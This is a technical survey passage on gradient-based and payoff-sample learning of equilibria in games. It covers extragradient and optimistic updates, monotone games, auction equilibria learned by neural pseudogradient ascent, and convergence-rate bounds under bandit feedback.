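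According to *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019), policy gradients have lower variance than evolution strategies when the strategy randomises a lot, but higher variance when it is almost deterministic. This is because the policy gradient estimate contains the factor $z/\sigma$, which grows without bound as the action noise shrinks. Policy gradient estimates therefore become noisier as the solver approaches an equilibrium in pure strategies.

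Kohring and colleagues observed this in first-price auctions, where the equilibrium is a pure bidding function. They compared three methods over 2,000 training steps: weight noise with 64 perturbations per step, REINFORCE with noisy bids, and exact derivatives of their smoothed auction. The table lists the average distance between the learned bids and the equilibrium bids.

| Method | Distance, 1 item | Distance, 8 items | Seconds per step, 1 item |
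|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Action noise | 0.021 | 0.187 | 0.009 |
| Derivatives of the smoothed auction | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.009 |

Weight noise was about twice as accurate as action noise but seventeen times slower per step, and smoothed derivatives outperformed both. The ranking partly depends on the measure. With one item, a bidder could gain at most 0.003 by deviating under action noise and 0.005 under weight noise. Payoffs are nearly flat around the best bid, so a visible error in the bids barely lowers the payoff. With eight items, action noise was worse on both measures, and a bidder could gain 0.331 by deviating, against 0.034 for the smoothed auction.

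## Learning dynamics: from gradient estimates to an equilibrium

A gradient shows each player how to improve against the others' current strategies, but the others update theirs at the same time. Whether the strategies converge, and to what point, depends on the game and the update rule.

Write $x$ for the parameters of all players and $v(x)$ for the list of their payoff gradients, where $v_i(x)=\nabla_{x_i}u_i(x)$ is the gradient of player $i$'s payoff in its own parameters. Simultaneous gradient ascent moves every player a step of size $s$ along its own gradient:

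$$x\leftarrow x+s\,v(x).$$

This works well in the Cournot game. At $(2,2)$ both slopes are 3, so with $s=0.1$ both firms move to 2.3. Each further step removes 30% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium at $(3,3)$. After ten steps both produce 2.97.

### A game where gradient ascent spirals outwards

Now let player 1 choose $x$ to maximise $xy$ while player 2 chooses $y$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, because neither player can change the payoff when the other chooses 0. Player 1's gradient is $y$ and player 2's is $-x$, so after one step the squared distance from the equilibrium is

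$$(x+sy)^2+(y-sx)^2=(1+s^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $s=0.1$, the squared distance to the equilibrium grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. The gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so the players circle it and drift outwards. A smaller step slows the drift but cannot reverse it. If both actions must stay in $[-1,1]$, the players end up circling along the boundary.

The average iterate does better than the last iterate. If the players start at distance 1 from the equilibrium, they are 1.64 away after 100 steps, but the average of all their iterates is only 0.26 away. Averaging is hard to use with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not average their strategies. Most recent work therefore looks for update rules whose last iterate converges.

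### Three repairs

The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move from the original point:

$$\hat x=x+s\,v(x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+s\,v(\hat x).$$

In the game $xy$, the trial step lets each player respond to where the other is heading, which turns the update slightly inwards. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $(1-s^2)^2+s^2=1-s^2+s^4$. At $s=0.1$, the squared distance falls to about 0.37 of its initial value after 100 steps. Each step needs two gradient estimates instead of one, which doubles the number of payoff queries.

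The optimistic gradient method, which goes back to Leonid Popov in 1980, saves the second estimate by extrapolating from the previous one:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+s\,v(x_t)+s\,[v(x_t)-v(x_{t-1})].$$

Its squared distance also falls to about 0.37 in 100 steps.

A third repair changes the payoffs. Player 1 maximises $xy-\frac{\eta}{2}(x-x_{\text{ref}})^2$ and player 2 minimises $xy+\frac{\eta}{2}(y-y_{\text{ref}})^2$, so each is penalised for moving away from a reference action. Gradient ascent converges in this modified game, but not to the original equilibrium at $(0,0)$. With $\eta=1$ and the reference at $(1,0)$, it converges to $(0.5,-0.5)$. That point is closer to $(0,0)$ than the reference, so the solver makes it the new reference and repeats. Each full round halves the squared distance to $(0,0)$.

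In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Ondřej Kubíček and colleagues applied this idea to mixed (random) strategies as part of a larger algorithm. They proved that a strong enough penalty makes gradient steps converge to a single point when the gradients change smoothly. They also proved that the sequence of references converges to an approximate equilibrium in zero-sum games whose payoff is concave in the maximiser's action and convex in the minimiser's, provided the solver finds each penalised solution exactly. The penalised version converged in three test games where plain gradient descent failed. When the researchers trained neural networks on sampled payoffs instead, the networks did not reach the exact equilibrium, but the penalty still improved the results at least tenfold.

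Noise affects the rules very differently. Suppose each gradient estimate has an independent error with mean zero, and the two players' errors have a combined mean squared size of $V$. The table follows from the update formulas for $xy$, with a starting distance of 1, $s=0.1$, $\eta=1$ and a new reference every 25 steps.

| Update rule | Gradient estimates per step | Squared distance after 100 exact steps | Average squared distance in the long run, with noise |
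|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 2.70 | grows without limit |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.37 | $1.02V$ |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.37 | $1.06V$ |
| Penalty towards a reference | 1 | 0.08 | $0.12V$ |

If payoff noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the solver takes central differences, perturbing each player by 0.1, then $V$ is 0.01. Extragradient then stalls about 0.1 from the equilibrium, and the penalised method about 0.03. Extragradient gets closer if it keeps the trial step long and shortens only the actual move. With a trial step of 0.5 and a move of 0.01, the squared distance settles near $0.013V$, although progress is slower. Reducing $s$ does not help extragradient, because the pull towards the equilibrium and the variance added by noise both shrink in proportion to $s^2$. The penalised method can use smaller steps within each round, because the penalty's pull shrinks only in proportion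 to $s$.

### Monotone games and potential games

The difference between the Cournot game and $xy$ comes down to one inequality. A game is monotone if, for any two profiles $x$ and $x'$,

$$\sum_i\langle v_i(x')-v_i(x),\,x_i'-x_i\rangle\le 0,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. It is strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever the profiles differ, and strongly monotone if the sum is at most $-\mu|x'-x|^2$ for some $\mu>0$. In 1965 J. Ben Rosen proved that a strictly monotone game in which each payoff is concave in the player's own action has exactly one equilibrium.

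In the Cournot game, let the two firms' quantities differ by $d_1$ and $d_2$ between the profiles. The slopes are $9-2x_1-x_2$ and $9-x_1-2x_2$, so the sum is

$$-(2d_1+d_2)d_1-(d_1+2d_2)d_2=-(d_1^2+d_2^2)-(d_1+d_2)^2\le-(d_1^2+d_2^2).$$

The game is strongly monotone with $\mu=1$. In the game $xy$ the sum is always zero, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. The pursuit game is not monotone, because its sum is $2(d_1^2-d_2^2)$, which is positive whenever player 1's action changes more than player 2's.

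Strong monotonicity guarantees progress towards an equilibrium $x^*$ at which all gradients are zero. If the gradients change at most $L$ times as fast as the strategies, expanding the square after one step gives

$$|x+s\,v(x)-x^*|^2\le(1-2s\mu+s^2L^2)\,|x-x^*|^2.$$

For small $s$ the factor is below 1. With $\mu=0$ and $L=1$ it is $1+s^2$, as in the game $xy$. A penalty with weight $\eta$ stops the spiral because it adds $\eta$ to $\mu$.

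In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ satisfies $v_i(x)=\nabla_{x_i}\Phi(x)$ for every player. Simultaneous gradient ascent is then ordinary gradient ascent on $\Phi$, so the players do not circle. The Cournot game has the potential $9(x_1+x_2)-x_1^2-x_2^2-x_1x_2$. The game $xy$ has no potential, because a potential would require the derivative of player 1's gradient in $y$ to equal the derivative of player 2's gradient in $x$, and these are $+1$ and $-1$. A game with a strictly concave potential is strictly monotone, but some potentials have several local maxima.

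### Convergence under noise

Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, proved convergence under variational stability, a weaker condition than strict monotonicity. An equilibrium $x^*$ is variationally stable if $\langle v(x),x-x^*\rangle<0$ at every other profile $x$, which means that the combined gradient $v(x)$ always points partly towards $x^*$. Their players use dual averaging, which adds up all past gradient estimates and maps the total back into the action set. The estimates may be noisy, but their errors must average to zero and have bounded variance.

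The last iterate converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 if the condition holds everywhere, and with high probability from nearby starting points if it holds only near the equilibrium. Play therefore converges to an equilibrium in every strictly monotone game and in every game with a concave potential, however large the noise. The expected number of steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

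A solver that queries payoffs meets the assumption only for the smoothed game. In the Cournot game this makes no difference, because smoothing leaves the slopes unchanged. In general, the perturbation must shrink as learning proceeds, which slows convergence, as in Bravo and colleagues' result for bandit feedback.

### What goes wrong without monotonicity

In the pursuit game, gradient ascent converges to a point that is not an equilibrium. Both players' gradients are $2(x-y)$, so they move in the same direction at the same speed. From $(0.1,0)$, both actions rise until player 1 reaches the end of the interval at 1, and then player 2 catches up. Both gradients are zero at $(1,1)$, so the process stops there. Player 1 earns nothing at this point but could earn 4 by jumping to $-1$, so exploitability is 4, the maximum in this game.

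Learning can also stop at a local equilibrium, where no player gains from a small change but some player would gain from a large one. If a player's payoff has two peaks in its own action, gradient ascent climbs whichever is closer. Perturbing the parameters helps only if the perturbation is wide enough to reach the other peak.

A weaker guarantee still holds for many gradient methods. They have no regret, meaning that in the long run no player would have done noticeably better with one fixed action throughout. The average play of such learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over action profiles, possibly with correlated actions, from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and Zhou point out that in finite games this set can include play that uses only strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than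 some alternative whatever the others do.

### Neural pseudogradient ascent in auctions

*Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* (Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, 2021) applied simultaneous gradient ascent to auctions. Its method, neural pseudogradient ascent, trains bidding networks by adding noise to their weights and averaging each perturbed network's payoffs over a batch of simulated auctions.

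In *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) tested the method in 21 auction settings, 18 of which have a known equilibrium. The networks had two hidden layers of ten units, or 141 weights when a bidder has one value and submits one bid. The solver first trained them to bid their full value, since a poor random start could leave a bidder bidding zero forever. Each gradient estimate used 64 perturbations and 262,144 simulated auctions per perturbation, or about 17 million auctions per bidder and step. With two bidders, a step took 0.31 seconds because a graphics processor simulated the auctions in parallel. This many queries would be impractical with a slow simulator.

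The table compares some of the learned strategies with the known equilibria. The payoff loss is what a bidder gives up by using the learned strategy when its rivals play the equilibrium. The last column estimates the most that a bidder could gain by deviating at any single value when all bidders use the learned strategies.

| Auction | Bidders | Payoff loss | Typical error in the bid | Largest gain at any value |
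|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, values uniform from 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.0000 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| First-price, values uniform from 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| First-price, Gaussian values (mean 15, standard deviation 10) | 2 | 0.0079 | 0.368 | 0.439 |
| First-price, Gaussian values (mean 15, standard deviation 10) | 10 | 0.0169 | 1.880 | 2.166 |
| Two-item auction, bidders for one item | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

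In the last auction, two local bidders want one item each and a global bidder wants both. With ten bidders and Gaussian values, typical bids are off by almost 2, but the loss is tiny. The errors are mostly in bids from low-value bidders, who almost never win. Those bids hardly affect average payoffs, so the gradient contains little information about them.

In a larger auction whose exact equilibrium is unknown, with six bidders and six items, neural pseudogradient ascent brought the estimated average gain from deviating below 0.002, less than 1% of the bidders' payoffs. The run took 81 minutes on one graphics processor. An earlier method based on best responses needed 54,384 processor-core hours but gave a stricter guarantee, limiting the gain to 0.0037 for every value a bidder might have, compared with 0.0109 for neural pseudogradient ascent.

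Heidekrüger and colleagues proved convergence when each bidder's expected payoff is strictly concave in its bid against every possible rival strategy, and when the networks have a particular convex structure, which the tested networks lacked. The concavity condition seemed to hold at the sampled bids, but it cannot hold for every rival strategy in a first-price auction. If a rival's bids cluster near 0.1 and near 0.5, a bidder with a high value has two payoff peaks, one just above each cluster.

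### Why symmetry supplies a potential

Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues offered a different explanation, arguing that training one network for all bidders turns the auction into a potential game, in which gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps converges to a local approximate equilibrium. A solver can use a single network in most auction models because the bidders are alike and share the same equilibrium strategy.

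The argument is easy to check when the shared strategy has one parameter. Take two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, and let each bid a fraction $a$ of its value. The slope of a bidder's expected payoff in its own fraction, when both use the same $a$, is

$$\frac{1-2a}{3a}.$$

This slope is the derivative of $\Phi(a)=\tfrac13(\ln a-2a)$, which has a single peak at $a=\tfrac12$. Gradient ascent climbs to this equilibrium, where everyone bids half their value. With one shared parameter, such a potential always exists because every continuous function of one variable is a derivative.

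With more parameters, a potential $\Phi$ need not exist. Suppose the bidders share the strategy $av+bv^2$ for a value $v$. If $\Phi$ existed, a small change in $b$ would change the slope in $a$ by as much as the same change in $a$ changes the slope in $b$. At the equilibrium $a=\tfrac12$, $b=0$, the two changes are $-1.5$ and $-1$ per unit. The update for two shared parameters therefore has no potential in this auction, and the symmetry argument does not explain why a network with 141 shared weights converges.

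### Convergence theory for first-price auctions

Monotonicity does not explain it either. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, proved that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are monotone, even with continuous values and bids. They also found that the Minty condition, $\langle v(x),x-x^*\rangle\le0$ for all $x$, a slightly weaker form of variational stability, holds in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but fails in first-price auctions. They showed that if gradient learning converges to a bid function that rises at least at some minimum rate, the limit is the equilibrium, but this result does not establish that it converges.

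The Minty condition fails in the two-bidder auction above when, for example, both bidders bid $0.8v$ for values up to 0.5 and $0.3+0.2v$ for higher values. Everyone with a value between 0 and 1 then bids more than the equilibrium bid $v/2$. But the bids of high-value bidders lie close together, so a slightly higher bid wins much more often, and the gradient pushes these bids even higher. As a result, the average squared distance from the equilibrium grows.

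Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, solved this problem by tracking the largest error over all values instead of the average. For two bidders with uniform values and a shared bid function $\alpha$, the gradient at value $v$ is

$$-v+\frac{v-\alpha(v)}{\alpha'(v)}.$$

The first term is the cost of paying more after a win. The second is the benefit of beating more rivals, which is larger when the bid function is flat. Let $y(v)=\alpha(v)-v/2$ be the error. In the limit of small steps, it changes over time at the rate

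$$-\frac{v}{\alpha'(v)}\,y'(v)-\frac{1}{\alpha'(v)}\,y(v).$$

The first part shifts errors towards higher values, and the second shrinks them. Where the error is largest, $y'$ is zero, so only the second part has an effect. The proof extends this argument to bid functions with kinks and flat stretches.

The dynamics converge to the equilibrium from every continuous, weakly increasing bid function with bids between zero and the bidder's value. With uniform values, the largest error after learning time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size) is at most $e^{-t}$ for two bidders and $(1+(n-2)t)^{-1/(n-2)}$ for $n\ge3$. These bounds guarantee an error of at most 0.1 after $t=2.3$ with two bidders, $t=9$ with three and $t=12.5$ million with ten. Learning slows as bidders are added because those with low values almost never win and so receive a very weak gradient. This is consistent with the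 inaccurate low bids that Heidekrüger and colleagues observed with ten bidders.

The theorem requires all bidders to use the same strategy and update it identically. On a fixed grid of values, convergence also holds when the gradient estimates have unbiased noise and the step sizes shrink, but the algorithm adjusts the bid at each grid value separately. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their weights link the bids at all values. The class of games excludes games with risk-averse bidders, all-pay contests, and price competition in which demand depends on the price.

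Höhener and Bichler (2026), in *Stability Beyond Minty*, addressed that last case, where the cheapest firm serves the market and each firm knows only its own cost. They showed that the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, then searched by computer for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every learning path until the path reaches the equilibrium. The search returned a candidate in all 243 cases, 111 of which demonstrably violate the Minty condition. The firms again share one strategy, which has only two to four straight segments because the search grows quickly with the number of segments.

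When bidders keep separate strategies, the known results concern average play. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) proved that if bidders follow exact gradients in an auction with a finite grid of values and bids, their average play approaches a set of outcomes smaller than the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In numerical tests with two bidders, this smaller set shrank towards the equilibrium as the grid became finer, though slowly for some value distributions. They have no general proof that it does so. In *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) showed that when bidders know each other's values, average play is almost efficient, with the item going to the bidder who values it most.

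| Result | Strategies | Gradients | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bichler and colleagues, 2026 | one shared by all | exact, or unbiased noise on a fixed grid | the current strategy |
| Höhener and Bichler | one shared by all, with few segments | exact or unbiased noise | the current strategy, given a valid Lyapunov function |
| Bürgermeister and colleagues | one per bidder, on a grid | exact | average play, to a set of outcomes |
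| Ahunbay and colleagues | one per bidder, on a grid, values known to all | online gradient ascent | average play, to an almost efficient outcome |

The evidence that separate networks trained on payoff samples reach an equilibrium is still experimental. Real auctions often have several classes of bidders with different value distributions, and *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (2023) extended neural pseudogradient ascent to such auctions by training several interacting networks. According to *Joint-Perturbation Simultaneous Pseudo-Gradient*, the learned strategies came close to the equilibrium in every model where it is known. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) adds two-sided markets, where buyers and sellers both submit bids and there are infinitely many equilibria. The method found equilibria there too, even though these markets cannot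 be strictly monotone games because they have more than one equilibrium.

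## How many payoff samples are needed in monotone games

Most proven bounds on the number of payoff samples concern monotone games, where the combined gradients never push play away from an equilibrium. Bravo and colleagues proved the first such bound. Their players have only bandit feedback, so the bound also holds with simulator access.

### One round of the algorithm

Each player keeps a current strategy $X$, called the pivot, and knows a ball of radius $r$ around some point $p$ that lies inside its action set. In round $n$, with step size $\gamma_n$ and perturbation size $\delta_n$, every player does the following:

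1. Draw a direction $Z$ at random from the unit sphere in its own $d$-dimensional action space.
2. Replace $Z$ by $W=Z-(X-p)/r$, which pulls the action slightly towards $p$.
3. Play $\hat X=X+\delta_n W$ at the same time as everyone else, and receive a single payoff $\hat u$.
4. Estimate the gradient as $\hat v=\frac{d}{\delta_n}\hat u\,Z$.
5. Move the pivot by a mirror step along $\hat v$.

The second step keeps the action feasible because $\hat X$ is then a weighted average of $X$ and $p+rZ$, with weights $1-\delta_n/r$ and $\delta_n/r$. Both points lie in the action set, which is convex.

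A mirror step picks the new pivot $x'$ that maximises $\gamma_n\langle\hat v,x'\rangle-D(x',X)$, where $D$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance built from a convex function $h$:

$$D(x',x)=h(x')-h(x)-\langle\nabla h(x),x'-x\rangle.$$

If $h$ is half the squared length, $D$ is half the squared distance, and the step is gradient ascent followed by a projection onto the action set. If the action is a list of shares that sum to one and $h$ is $\sum_j x_j\log x_j$, the step multiplies each share by $e^{\gamma_n\hat v_j}$ and rescales, so the shares stay positive without a projection.

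In the Cournot game, suppose both firms have their pivots at 2, with $p=r=4.5$ and $\delta=0.1$. The adjustment moves each to about 2.06. If firm 1 then draws $+1$ and firm 2 draws $-1$, they produce 2.16 and 1.96 and earn 10.54 and 9.56. Their gradient estimates are 105 and $-96$, although the true slope is 3 for both. With a step size of 0.001, the pivots move to 2.11 and 1.90. Firm 2 has moved away from 3, and the pair moves towards $(3,3)$ only on average over many such rounds.

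### Where the first rate comes from

Let $E_n$ be the mean squared distance from the equilibrium after $n$ rounds. In a strongly monotone game, one round changes it roughly as follows, where $c$, $C$ and $C'$ are constants:

$$E_{n+1}\le(1-c\gamma_n)E_n+C\gamma_n\delta_n+C'\frac{\gamma_n^2}{\delta_n^2}.$$

The first term is the pull toward equilibrium from strong monotonicity, the second is the bias from smoothing, and the third is the variance of the single-payoff estimate. The pull balances the other two when the error is about $\delta_n+\gamma_n/\delta_n^2$. With $\gamma_n=1/n$ and $\delta_n=n^{-q}$, this is $n^{-q}+n^{2q-1}$. A larger $q$ reduces the bias but increases the variance, and the two terms shrink at the same rate when $q=1/3$. Bravo and colleagues proved that the mean squared distance to equilibrium then falls as $n^{-1/3}$.

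With noisy gradients instead of payoffs, there is no bias and the variance does not grow, so the error is of order $\gamma_n$, or $1/n$. Both results require the constant in front of $1/n$ in the step size to be large enough for the game's degree of strong monotonicity. A payoff simulator does not return this degree, so the user has to guess it or tune the step size.

### Reaching the faster rate

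The exponent of 1/3 came from the proof and not from the algorithm. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, analysed nearly the same procedure and proved a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, which Bravo and colleagues had conjectured. They treat each round as a step of noisy gradient ascent in a slightly different game, the one with smoothed payoffs. In that game the estimates have no bias. Its equilibrium lies within a constant times $\delta$ of the original one, so smoothing adds only $\delta^2$ to the squared distance, where the older argument had charged $\delta$. The balance becomes

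$$\delta_n^2+\frac{\gamma_n}{\delta_n^2}=n^{-2q}+n^{2q-1},$$

and $q=1/4$ gives $n^{-1/2}$.

The argument works only if the smoothed game is also strongly monotone. To ensure this, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues assume that $\delta$ is small and that the second derivatives of the payoffs change gradually. Bravo and colleagues did not need the assumption about second derivatives, and it is unnecessary when there is only one player.

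Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, reached the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without that assumption. Their algorithm fits the perturbation to the shape of the action set with a barrier function, which grows without bound at the edge of the set. For a firm that can produce between 0 and 9, a suitable barrier is $-\log x-\log(9-x)$. The firm perturbs its quantity up or down by the inverse square root of the barrier's second derivative, which is 3.2 at a quantity of 4.5 but only 0.5 at 0.5. Every trial action is therefore feasible without a pull towards the centre, and perturbations stay large away from the edges. A further term shrinks them over time.

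In experiments on Cournot competition, a proportional-share auction and a zero-sum game, this algorithm outperformed the older one. Its updates are harder to compute because, with the barrier, the new pivot usually has no closed-form expression. The extra computation hardly matters when each simulator run is slow.

### The single-player lower bound

A game with one player is an ordinary optimisation problem, so a limit on optimisation from noisy payoffs also limits game solvers. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that for any way of choosing $T$ queries there is a smooth, strongly convex cost function $F$ of $d$ variables on which the expected error is at least

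$$0.004\,\min\{1,\,d/\sqrt T\}.$$

The error here is the excess cost $F(\bar w)-F(w^*)$, where $\bar w$ is the returned point and $w^*$ is the minimizer. For the functions in the proof, this is at most 1.75 times the squared distance from $\bar w$ to $w^*$, so the same order holds for squared distance. This order matches the rate that Lin and colleagues and Drusvyatskiy and colleagues achieve.

The proof hides the answer from anyone who only sees noisy costs. In one dimension, it uses the pair of functions

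$$F(w)=w^2-\frac{ew}{1+(w/e)^2},\qquad e=+\mu\ \text{or}\ e=-\mu.$$

For $\mu=0.1$, the two minima are about 0.07 apart, but the two functions never differ by more than $\mu^2=0.01$. If each query has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a solver needs on the order of 10,000 queries to tell the functions apart, wherever it queries. Halving $\mu$ halves the distance between the minima and requires sixteen times as many queries, so the squared distance shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of queries $T$.

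| What each player observes | Source | Mean squared distance after $n$ rounds | Rounds for 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient | Bravo and colleagues | $n^{-1}$ | 100 |
| One payoff | Bravo and colleagues | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000,000 |
| One payoff | Lin and colleagues; Drusvyatskiy and colleagues | $n^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |

In the Cournot game, where each firm earns about 9, a mean squared distance of 0.01 implies an expected exploitability of at most 0.0225.

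The constants can matter more than the exponents. For the Cournot game, the formula of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, with its explicit constants, guarantees a mean squared distance of 0.01 after about $3\times10^{13}$ rounds. The constant in Shamir's lower bound is so small that for $d=1$ the bound allows a solver to reach 0.01 with a single query. The two results agree on how the number of runs grows as the target gets smaller, but they are little help in estimating how many runs a particular game will take.

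The lower bound also depends on the noise, and does not apply if payoffs are exact.

### Why the Cournot game is easier

Shamir found that the $1/\sqrt T$ limit does not apply to quadratic functions, for which the best possible error is of order $d^2/T$. Wide perturbations add no bias for quadratics, so the solver never has to shrink them and the variance stays bounded. The minimum can also be located despite the noise, because the difference between two quadratics with different minima grows as one moves away from those minima.

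Because the Cournot payoffs are quadratic, the effect of the perturbation size can be calculated directly. With steps of $1/n$ and exact payoffs, the pivots' mean squared distance from $(3,3)$ settles at about $9{,}700/n$ for a perturbation of 0.1 and about $94/n$ for a perturbation of 1. Reducing this distance to 0.01 takes about 970,000 payoffs with the smaller perturbation and 9,400 with the larger.

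Only a solver with a simulator can take full advantage of this. Firms that learn in a live market must play the perturbed quantities, and with a perturbation of 1 they would earn an average of 8 instead of 9 at the equilibrium pivots. Shamir proved a corresponding gap. The average regret, meaning the average loss from the queries themselves, cannot fall faster than $d/\sqrt T$ even for quadratics.

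### Dimension and number of players

Shamir's bound implies that the number of noisy payoffs must grow with the square of the dimension $d$, even for quadratics. The number of samples that gradient methods need does not depend explicitly on $d$. If the noise comes from drawing a random data point in a regression problem, Shamir's second algorithm needs a number of payoffs proportional to only $d$.

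With several players, Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, bound the mean squared distance to the equilibrium after $n$ payoffs by a term of order $Nd/\sqrt n$, for $N$ players with $d$ parameters each. Ten players with ten parameters each would need about $10^8$ payoffs to reach 0.01, compared with 10,000 for a single parameter. The bound of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues grows faster with the number of players. With the other constants fixed, the number of rounds is proportional to $N^3D^2$, where $D$ is the total number of parameters. Part of this growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the size of the combined gradient estimate by $ND^2$ when the sum of the players' squared dimensions would suffice. For ten players with one parameter each, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10.

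Tatarenko and Kamgarpour also replace strong monotonicity with strong variational stability, which requires only that the combined gradient's pull towards the equilibrium be at least a constant multiple of the distance from it. In one of their examples, three players choose $a_1,a_2,a_3$ between $-1$ and 2, and player $i$ has cost $a_1a_2a_3+a_i^2$. The game is not monotone, but the pull towards its equilibrium at $(0,0,0)$ is strong enough everywhere, so the same rates hold.

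### What a second query buys

Subtracting a second payoff removes the payoff level, the main source of variance in a single-payoff estimate. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour observe this second payoff at the unperturbed profile. All players perturb and observe a payoff, then all return to their pivots and observe another, and each player uses the difference. The difference is proportional to the perturbation, so the variance stays bounded after dividing by the perturbation, however small it becomes. The bound on the mean squared distance improves to order $N^2d^2/n$, the same dependence on $n$ as with noisy gradients.

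Under strict bandit feedback, this would require the players to agree on when to keep their actions fixed. A solver that controls the simulator can do it directly, or can perturb one player at a time. These options need different numbers of payoffs in the Cournot game. The table below gives the number needed to bring the mean squared distance down to 0.01 when payoffs are exact. The first three rows use steps of $1/n$ and a long-run approximation, and the last starts at $(2,2)$ with steps of 0.1.

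| Queries | Payoffs needed |
|---|---|
| One per round, both firms perturbed by 0.1 | about 970,000 |
| One per round, both firms perturbed by 1 | about 9,400 |
| Two per round, the second at the pivots | about 720 |
| Four per round, central differences for one firm at a time | 32 |

The last row is so low because holding the rival fixed removes the noise that joint perturbation leaves even at the equilibrium.

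With $d$ parameters per player, a central difference along a random Gaussian direction is no longer exact, but its error is proportional to the player's own gradient, which vanishes at an equilibrium inside the action sets. For exact, smooth payoffs and small perturbations, one step of size $s$ multiplies the mean squared distance by at most

$$1-2s\mu+(d+2)s^2L^2.$$

The constants $\mu$ and $L$ are the same as in the bound for exact gradients, which has 1 in place of $d+2$. The solver must take steps $d+2$ times smaller, but the distance still shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is faster than any power of $1/n$. At an equilibrium on the boundary, a player's gradient may be nonzero, so some noise remains and the rate falls back to $1/n$.

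### When noise removes the advantage

If the simulator is random, the two queries in a pair can share their random numbers or draw fresh ones. With shared numbers, and payoffs that vary smoothly with the action for any given draw, the difference behaves like a noisy gradient with bounded variance, and the rate is $1/n$. With fresh numbers, the noise in the two payoffs does not cancel. If each payoff has noise variance $v$, a central difference with perturbation $\delta$ has a noise term of $v/(2\delta^2)$, which grows as $\delta$ shrinks, just as in the single-payoff estimate. Differencing still removes the part due to the payoff level, which can improve the constant by a large factor, but the rate is again $n^{-1/2}$. No other pairing can improve this rate, because Shamir's lower bound covers every querying strategy in which each query has independent noise.

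Payoffs that jump are an intermediate case. An example is the earlier bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.2 in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the variance of the central difference of this bidder's payoff when the solver tries bids slightly above and below 0.2.

| Step either side of 0.2 | Same rival bid in both runs | Fresh rival bid in each run |
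|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 431 |
| 0.001 | 359 | 43,200 |

Each tenfold reduction of the step $\delta$ multiplies the variance by about 10 with a shared rival bid and by about 100 with fresh ones. With a shared bid, the variance is of order $1/\delta$, so the earlier balance becomes $\delta^2+\gamma/\delta$. This gives a rate of $n^{-2/3}$, or about 1,000 iterations for a mean squared distance of 0.01. First-price auctions are not monotone, so this is only a rough guide to how many samples accurate gradients need there.

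### Games that are only monotone

The game $xy$ and many other zero-sum games are monotone but not strongly monotone, so the bounds above do not cover them. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019) introduced a payoff-only algorithm that converges in such games using a penalty that fades over time, but did not establish its convergence rate.

Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, proved a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for the last iterate after $T$ rounds. Their algorithm combines the barrier-shaped perturbation of Lin and colleagues with a second convex function $p$, which must be no more curved than any player's cost function. The error is the Bregman divergence built from $p$, which can be much smaller than the squared distance. Suppose player 1 minimizes $x^4+xy$ and player 2 minimizes $y^4-xy$. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$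 and $p(x)=x^4$ is a valid choice, for which the divergence between 0 and $x$ is $3x^4$. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an action 0.24 away from equilibrium, and the guaranteed rate for squared distance is only $T^{-1/8}$. If $p$ is linear, which the conditions also permit, the divergence is zero everywhere and the theorem gives no bound on the distance to equilibrium.

The proof also needs the combined gradients to stay monotone after the curvature of $p$ is subtracted, which its assumptions do not guarantee. For example, if the two players minimize $\frac12x^2+xy$ and $\frac12y^2+xy$, the game is monotone and $p(x)=\frac12x^2$ meets the stated requirements. But every profile of the form $(a,-a)$ is an equilibrium, and the argument would imply that the players converge to all of them at once. The proof therefore establishes the rate only where the extra condition holds, as in the example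 with fourth powers.

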